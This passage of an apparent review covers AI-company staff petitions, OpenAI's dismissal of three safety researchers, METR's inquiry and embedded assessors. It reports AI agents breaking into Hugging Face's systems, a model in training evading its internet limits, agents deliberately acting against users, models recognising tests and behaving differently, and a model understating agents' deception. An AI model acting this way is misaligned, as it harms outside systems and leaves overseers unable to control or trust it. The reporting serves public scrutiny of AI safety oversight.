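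Turner gave the most specific account of trying to change a company from inside. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner opposed Google's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon, which he said placed no limits on "killer robots or mass spying". He gave Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Turner testified that the two "never finished evaluating it" and that "Google signed while they waited."

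His complaint resembles Kalinowski's about OpenAI's Pentagon deal, but he named the people involved and described a document that Google should still have. His account does not show that the executives deliberately ignored him, and Google might have rejected his terms even after a full review. It suggests that an employee can take a concern to the chief executive, be heard politely, and still not affect the decision, because nobody has to wait for an answer before deciding.

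## Petitions and public statements by current employees

Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner had all left their companies before they testified in New York. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI (Fortune, 2026).

Employees who stay at the company keep their access to its newest models and test results. They can keep arguing with decision-makers and later tell outsiders whether anything has changed. But the company still pays them and can dismiss them. They usually also hold equity, which may lose value if investors believe their warning, so outsiders have to guess how much they are holding back because of these risks.

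Employees take less risk when they speak as a group. A company can easily dismiss one critic, but not several hundred people who include its chief scientist. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 withheld their names. Two years later, some of OpenAI's most senior executives and hundreds of their colleagues signed a petition about the speed of AI development. Unlike the letter, the petition contained no accusations against any company.

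### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) treated the attack on Hugging Face as the trigger.

In three paragraphs, the signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that the world may need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

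They didn't say what the tools would be. One might be a way for the United States and China to check that neither was training a larger model than agreed. Without such a tool, a company that slowed down could not tell whether its rivals had done the same.

The signers asked for the ability to slow AI down but left open when anyone should use it, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign. They asked nothing of their own employers. But John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted AI companies to voluntarily start designing mechanisms for a slowdown before the government got involved.

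Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

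Most company leaders reacted warmly. Anthropic endorsed the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point have to control the pace of AI, and that it hoped to join a government-led effort to develop the means to do so. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American-led international body with the power to slow the whole industry if necessary. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing on the day of the petition that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger, although his chief scientist had signed it.

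Huxiu also reported a suspicion that companies losing their lead wanted regulators to rewrite the rules for them. Executives and shareholding staff at those companies could profit from limits that kept competitors from catching up. But limits on everyone would also stop the leader from pulling further ahead, and the petition proposed no specific rule that readers could check for favouritism.

In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, a demand the petition had left out.

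### What the 394 OpenAI signatures show

Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees signed, equal to about 9% of the roughly 4,500 people the company employed in March 2026. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If it hired at a steady rate, the share in late July was nearer 6% or 7%.

About 10% of OpenAI's workforce signed, which is a lot for a public statement about the dangers of their own industry, but this is little evidence of what the other 90% think. Some presumably disagreed, and others may never have read the petition or may avoid signing anything political. The workforce also includes sales staff and lawyers, who had less reason to sign. If OpenAI had 1,500 technical staff and all the signers were among them, 26% of the technical staff would have signed.

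The number could also overstate how worried the staff were. Because the chief scientist and the chief research officer were on the list, signing carried little risk and might have pleased a manager. The signers also didn't threaten to do anything if the government ignored them. In November 2023, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board stepped down, and the board gave in within two days.

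### Hubinger and Marks

In September, the day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it, as Stanciuc reported.

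Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also backed Coxon, in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" the systems towards better behaviour.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess, but he should know better than almost anyone whether Anthropic has a plan, because making one is a large part of his job. He also had reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public share offering in June, and he was telling its future investors that it had not solved the central problem in his field. If he wanted a bigger budget for alignment, he could have called the problem unsolved in an internal meeting instead of in public. Marks's remark about seniority is easier to doubt because he gave no data, though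 an anonymous staff survey could test it.

Neither man concluded that Anthropic should stop. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon gave a similar explanation.

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist published his own warning on the company's website. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. That same week, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

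### Selsam's statement

Dan Selsam has spent almost five years at OpenAI making models more capable, most recently by finding ways to train them on less data. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which he published by the end of September, he welcomed the companies' new proposals for outside oversight and international coordination. But he argued that pacing would not be enough, because researchers are losing the ability to find out how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being watched.

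He argues that training gives models goals that nobody intended, and that models often do extreme things to achieve them. He also argues that a model that could overpower humanity would have many new ways to pursue such goals. He concludes that nobody should be confident such a model would stay within the bounds its developers set.

To support the first premise, he points to the groups of agents that had recently attacked other companies' systems. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the good of the group. He argues that even someone who knew every mistake OpenAI had made would not have predicted this.

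Selsam expects future evidence to look much more reassuring, because developers will train models to do well on measures of alignment, and the models will recognise researchers' traps and behave well in them. He suspects that current models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour is any evidence of alignment. Better models may not solve the problem, since they might slant their advice on alignment.

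This makes his position hard to test, because no behavioural experiment can prove him wrong if good behaviour never counts in a model's favour. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as readings of its internal activity, might still do so, but researchers would first have to show that the readings are reliable. He also claims more than his premises support when he predicts that a sufficiently powerful model would "probably" destroy humanity. The premises give good reason to be unsure how it would behave, but they don't make any one outcome likely.

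The most useful evidence in Selsam's statement is about his own work. In a passage that Kokotajlo read to the Senate, Selsam admitted, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said he struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. The admission reflects poorly on him, and he made it while still working at the company, so he had more to lose than Coxon, who told the New York City Council that people no longer checked AI-written code carefully.

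### The letters on military use

Earlier in the year, staff had asked their employers for something much more specific. The Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models. When Anthropic refused, the government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation previously used only for foreign companies.

During that dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse to let the companies' models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They believed the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where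 the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

"Pacing the Frontier" later described a similar problem, in which no company dares to hold back alone. But the military letter asked for something Google and OpenAI could have done without waiting for the government.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on the letter by 27 February, and the total later approached 900. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reported 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The 93 were about 2% of OpenAI's staff and less than a quarter of the number who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The two causes differ, and opposing a contract an employer wants is also riskier than signing a petition alongside its chief scientist.

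The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees separately asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for the same limits. In March, Dean was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. They signed as individuals and warned that punishing Anthropic would hurt the whole American AI industry (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

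On the afternoon of 27 February, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. The company concluded it within hours, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026).

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a contract for classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) carried their statement. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

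IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that the contract ruled out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gave Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Turner's claim that the deal had no limits therefore seems too strong given the wording, but Google would have little power to enforce those limits. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote of feeling "incredibly ashamed" to work there. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract the same day.

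### Decisions that followed staff pressure

The clearest success came in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Fortune (2026) notes that the protest also made Google wary of defence work generally. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, so the military still had the technology. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so Google's leaders could argue even more easily that refusing would achieve nothing.

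OpenAI's revision of its Pentagon deal is the best candidate in 2026 for a company decision changed by staff pressure. By 3 March, four days after concluding the deal, OpenAI was renegotiating it to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. According to Fortune (2026), Altman conceded in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed". Some OpenAI researchers had criticised the deal publicly, but customers were angry too, and uninstalls of the ChatGPT app reportedly rose by 295% in one day. Staff pressure probably helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

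The evidence that "Pacing the Frontier" changed a company's decisions is weaker. Nolan attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern within the industry, but both companies were also investigating models that had attacked outside systems, which is reason enough to pause. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after the petition appeared. On 12 September, Altman and Amodei both promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The petition had not asked for this, and Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face are at least as likely to have prompted these promises.

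### Tolerance and influence

The companies deserve some credit for tolerating these statements. OpenAI published Pachocki's warning on its own website, and before they were dismissed, Korbak and colleagues felt encouraged to disagree openly and consult outside experts. Two years earlier, the company had been asking departing staff never to criticise it. An engineer who has seen colleagues speak freely is also more likely to report a failed test.

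However, most of the statements the companies welcomed put little pressure on them. "Pacing the Frontier" called for government action that OpenAI and Anthropic already said they supported. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but so did Amodei. But when staff opposed a particular contract, OpenAI and Google both signed it within hours.

The two explanations are compatible, since managers can sincerely enjoy an argument and still do what they had planned. Based on the evidence from 2026, I think staff could freely express opinions about AI risk but had little influence over what their companies did about it. To tell whether that has changed, Kokotajlo proposed looking at whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's progress towards automating AI research slows down, as it should if they are really pacing themselves. Outsiders could check this only if the companies published consistent measurements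 of that progress.

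## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to examine what the agents had done, and METR published its findings in late August. Five weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and he says OpenAI dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR.

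### METR's investigation

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee. Eight days later it added that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were assessing how the models had behaved. METR had published similar work in May, a study of the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models for the study. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

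Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), beSpacific's repost of METR's summary. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR wrote that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). This excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, another repost, reports that OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope and that METR took no payment.

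Readers discussed further limits in the comments on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The team could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. To read the huge number of records, the team relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, and found that it sometimes understated how deceptive the agents had been. One version of GPT-5.6 had taken a small part in the attack.

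METR's August report therefore contains a lot about the agents and very little about OpenAI's safety practice. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before it came out, people had believed only one or two agents were involved. The clearest admission about safety practice came in OpenAI's own technical report, where the company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR went on to call for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, which its own investigation had largely left out.

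One forum reader argued that no other industry would call METR's report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access after the next incident. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned to allow only two days, but let the team return twice when its data proved inadequate. METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill, but it disclosed the limits on its work and published a finding that embarrassed the company. OpenAI's influence therefore probably affected what METR could examine more than what it concluded.

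### The dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about security concerns over a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Some people at OpenAI evidently suspected the three researchers of being the article's source, which they deny. OpenAI dismissed them at the end of September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, saying the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

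OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). Korbak later said he was called into a meeting with the head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

The table shows each person's account, from the joint letter of 8 October and posts on X that day, alongside what OpenAI has said.

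| | Tomek Korbak | Jasmine Wang | Mikita Balesni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Studied how well people can monitor models by reading their reasoning; METR's technical contact | Programme manager on the safety team; co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe | Tested models for misalignment; helped investigate the Hugging Face incident; worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable |
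| Reason the person reports | OpenAI told him verbally that it was the way he communicated with METR | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email | The letter gives none; he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests |
| The person's answer | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting; IT did not remove it when she asked; she reported an accidental click within minutes | He consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior leaders supported the work |
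| What OpenAI has said | He broke clear policies on sensitive information; it has not linked this to METR | She broke the same policies; no specifics | He broke the same policies; no specifics |
| What remains undisclosed | Which messages were at issue, and which rule they broke | Whether OpenAI found anything besides the email | What he shared, with whom, and who had approved it |

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" involving multiple violations. Wang's account is hard to reconcile with this. If she opened one email by accident and reported it immediately, OpenAI either found something else or punished a minor mistake very severely. Her account is the easiest to check, because the email system should have recorded when she opened the message, the IT department should have her request to remove the access, and the executive could confirm whether she reported it.

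The other two cases depend more on what the rules were. OpenAI called its policies "clear", but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". OpenAI could do a lot to settle the disagreement by publishing the policies that applied in July, August and September, with the date of each change, without revealing anything private about the three researchers.

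In their carefully worded defence, they wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to act within the policies, and that Balesni acted in good faith and within the company's norms. Both statements could be true even if Korbak or Balesni broke a written rule that colleagues routinely ignored. Removing sensitive details also requires judging what is sensitive, and OpenAI may have disagreed with Balesni's judgement.

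The letter also mentions a rumour at OpenAI that somebody had shared a memo written for the board. The researchers said that nobody had raised this with them and that they believed the rumour rested on a mistaken assumption. If the memo played a part in OpenAI's decision, the company dismissed them without hearing their answer to one of the accusations. If it didn't, the rumour shows how quickly staff speculate when their employer gives no details.

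### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They made three recommendations and did not ask for their jobs back.

The three researchers first asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

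They also asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable. Developers can currently catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Korbak had been investigating why this had become harder with Astra-class models. The researchers argued that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not adopt designs that make it less effective.

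Finally, they recommended that OpenAI publicly reaffirm its support for open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers, and set out what such discussions may include. This request relates most directly to their own cases, since they said that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

OpenAI's leaders publicly agree with much of the second recommendation. The letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed anyone merely for worrying about the problem. But Balesni was working on commitments between companies, which might have stopped OpenAI from using a design that gave it a commercial advantage. OpenAI's leaders could share the concern and still resent his efforts to turn it into a binding limit, which is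 a possible motive but isn't evidence that they acted on it.

OpenAI replied on X the next day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that OpenAI gave no further specifics.

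Employers often have good reasons to say little about a dismissal. Details could embarrass the people involved, invite a lawsuit or reveal the information the company wanted to protect. But because OpenAI has said so little, outsiders have only its word that an investigation took place and was thorough. The researchers have given details that OpenAI could contradict, which makes their account somewhat more credible, though all three have an interest in how people see their dismissal.

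The warning about fear among staff applies whether OpenAI or the three researchers are right. An employee who hears that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues over sensitive information, but doesn't hear what they did with it, may avoid anything that looks similar. Wang told those who remained that they "could be next, without being told why". So far, the evidence that staff have become more cautious comes from the three researchers. OpenAI could test this by asking METR whether employees now take longer to answer METR's questions.

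### Why confidentiality matters, and what vague rules cost

OpenAI has a good argument for strict rules. A company will let outside assessors inspect unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems only if it can control who receives what. If an employee alone decides that a document is safe to share and is wrong, the company's lawyers will have good reason to keep the next assessor out. On this view, dismissing someone who bypasses the procedure protects cooperation with assessors, even if the person meant well.

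This argument works only if employees can tell what the procedure is. Suppose METR asks an engineer whether OpenAI ran a particular test before the incident, and the engineer knows the answer. If the rules clearly allow it, the engineer can tell METR within a minute. If the rules are vague and three colleagues have just lost their jobs, the engineer will send the question to the legal department, which may take a week to respond. METR had only six days at OpenAI, so it might leave without the answer even though nobody had refused.

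Vague rules also give the company an unfair advantage, because it can tolerate informal cooperation while this is useful and punish it later. The company benefits from the trust an employee builds with the assessor but leaves the employee to bear the risk of a misunderstanding.

Both arguments apply mainly to Korbak and Balesni. Cooperating with METR does not require access to an executive's email, so clearer rules about assessors would not excuse Wang if she had deliberately read private messages. If her account is accurate, she did nothing deliberate, and the need for confidentiality hardly explains her dismissal either.

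*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence against relying on self-policing. The dismissals do not show that OpenAI retaliated against anyone. But Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, has a strong point about who judges such cases, because OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach, chose the penalty and decided how much the public would learn. Whether the law would protect the three researchers depends partly on facts that OpenAI has not released.

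### Two earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case was similar. OpenAI dismissed him from its Superalignment team in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had first checked it for sensitive material, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. Balesni defended himself in much the same terms two and a half years later.

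Aschenbrenner had earlier written a memo warning the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said that human resources gave him a warning over the memo, and that OpenAI told him it was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied any connection between the memo and the dismissal. An employer can have mixed motives, and might overlook a small breach by someone it likes but use the same breach to remove someone it finds difficult.

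His dismissal weakens both sides' arguments about 2026. Staff should have learned from it that OpenAI might not accept "this is how we normally work" as a defence, even from someone who had tried to remove sensitive details. But OpenAI then had more than two years to write a clear rule about sharing safety research with outsiders. If employees were still relying on informal norms in the summer of 2026, OpenAI bears much of the responsibility.

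Ryan Beiermeister's case is different. OpenAI dismissed her as vice president for product policy in January 2026, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". Before her dismissal, she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT users have erotic conversations, because she thought it could harm them. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

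The accusation against Beiermeister did not involve confidential information, so her case reveals little about OpenAI's rules on outside contacts. It is more relevant to the suspicion that people who object to the company's plans tend to lose their jobs. In all three episodes, OpenAI accused someone who worked on safety or policy of misconduct, the person disputed it, and the company denied that their objections had played any part.

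Five people in two and a half years is too few to establish a pattern, especially at a company with thousands of employees. Journalists are also much more likely to report the dismissal of a known critic than of an engineer who never complained. A better test would be how OpenAI has treated other staff for similar conduct. If it found product staff sharing comparable documents with business partners and only warned them, the dismissals look like retaliation. If it dismissed those people too, its explanation becomes much more believable. OpenAI has the records needed for that comparison, and a board committee could examine them without making them public.

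### The promise of embedded assessors

On 22 September, ten days after Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle is that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before publishing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense when a finding would show attackers how to get in, but when the finding is a management failure, it gives the company less reason to act quickly.

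Anthropic, which had made a similar promise, acted first. By mid-October it had given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but it had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The assessors may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk to the researchers responsible. But OpenAI offered access only to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

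METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can choose its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. This is a big improvement on July, when METR had to study a single week of events and could not run the main model. However, OpenAI still chose which training run METR will examine.

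Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's safeguards, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks there checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

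The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked more like contract work than an outside assessment. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

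Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, welcomed the four agreements because the partners were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he concluded that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Most of the assessors have a fixed subject and will leave after weeks or months, whereas an employee who notices something odd in one project can often ask about it in another, and may stay for years. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He hoped that the pilot would lead to the fuller access Altman had described.

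The terms for publishing are better than the access might suggest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If material is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects what readers can judge.

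Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but a problem that an employee reports to an assessor may not appear in the public report unless there is other evidence of it.

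OpenAI has therefore begun to write down some of the rules the three researchers asked for. However, these publication terms bind the assessor, and employees also need to know which answers are safe to give. The terms would not have helped Balesni much either, because the other companies he was dealing with about limits on new designs were not assessing OpenAI.

As far as is publicly known, none of the three has sued OpenAI, and METR has not given an account of its exchanges with Korbak. METR knows what he told it and could say whether anything seemed improper at the time, but it needs OpenAI's permission to continue its assessments, so it has a strong reason to stay out of the dispute.

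## David Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, days before news broke of the three dismissals, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on safety tests. On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, wrote in The Atlantic that he had resigned and that the company's "culture is broken". The cancellation suggests that safety staff can stop a launch, but Robinson, who had seen a dozen launches from the inside, thought the company was not taking enough care.

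### Robinson's argument

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, long enough to count himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". He ran the safety team's transparency work, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the essay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he wanted the debate to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside AI companies.

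Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its guardrails. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and a second failure, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he also asked readers to imagine agents that work like ransomware gangs, never sleep, and lock hospitals out of their computers.

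Robinson then cited Paul Christiano, who warned when he joined OpenAI's board of a real near-term risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, the time for trial and error is over, because developers may not get another chance after some mistakes. They would have to get things nearly right the first time, without counting on a few people to rescue the situation afterwards.

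Robinson's account is part testimony and part forecast. He reported that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running reactors without a meltdown or keeping a financial system stable. OpenAI employs thousands of people, so some could have had that experience without his meeting them. But Robinson oversaw 12 launch reports, so he would probably have come across any who played a significant part in release decisions. OpenAI could quickly check this against its staff's CVs.

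These claims are easier to assess than the probabilities other insiders have given, because OpenAI's calendars would show how long its staff had between launches. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who later became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote in Time that the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI was around 50%, which nobody can check.

Robinson did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). In an NPR interview a week later, he repeated that the culture was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

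Many readers were unimpressed. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, commenters complained of yet another resignation essay from someone whose stock options had already vested, and some suspected a stunt to promote OpenAI's share offering. Others wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold, which would be useful to know. Robinson did disclose that he had hired a public relations firm, adding that "the decision to speak out is mine alone". But his wealth has no bearing on his argument about trial and error, which depends on how OpenAI works.

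### The comparison with nuclear power

Robinson wants frontier AI companies to run the way nuclear plants and major airports do, with several overlapping safeguards and "careful, time-consuming planning". "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

Engineers build in redundancy so that no single mistake can cause an accident. If three safeguards each fail independently once in a hundred times, all three will fail together once in a million times. The model that got around its internet limits had passed the first safeguard. The second, the monitor, worked, but the third, the automatic shutdown, did not, so the outcome depended on a person reading the alert in time.

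The difficult part is making the layers independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so one event disabled two layers. The problem could be worse with AI because an agent that is good at hacking, unlike a reactor, can look for a weakness that several of its safeguards share. If one flaw defeats all three layers, the chance of failure goes back to one in a hundred.

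Another difficulty for Robinson is that these industries learned much of what they know from accidents. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect each other's plants, only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Reactors also change slowly, so an operator can spend years planning for one design, while OpenAI replaces its best model every few months. Still, an AI company can adopt independent safeguards, rehearsed emergency procedures and outside inspections without first having the accidents that led other industries to use them.

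The largest gap is that nobody knows how to verify a very capable model's goals, and nuclear practice would not fill it. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse". He pointed out that the field lacks even a full definition of alignment, and that models may already recognise tests and behave differently in them. He called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds significantly stronger models. Taken literally, that would require a pause of unknown length, which is a much bigger demand than hiring reactor engineers.

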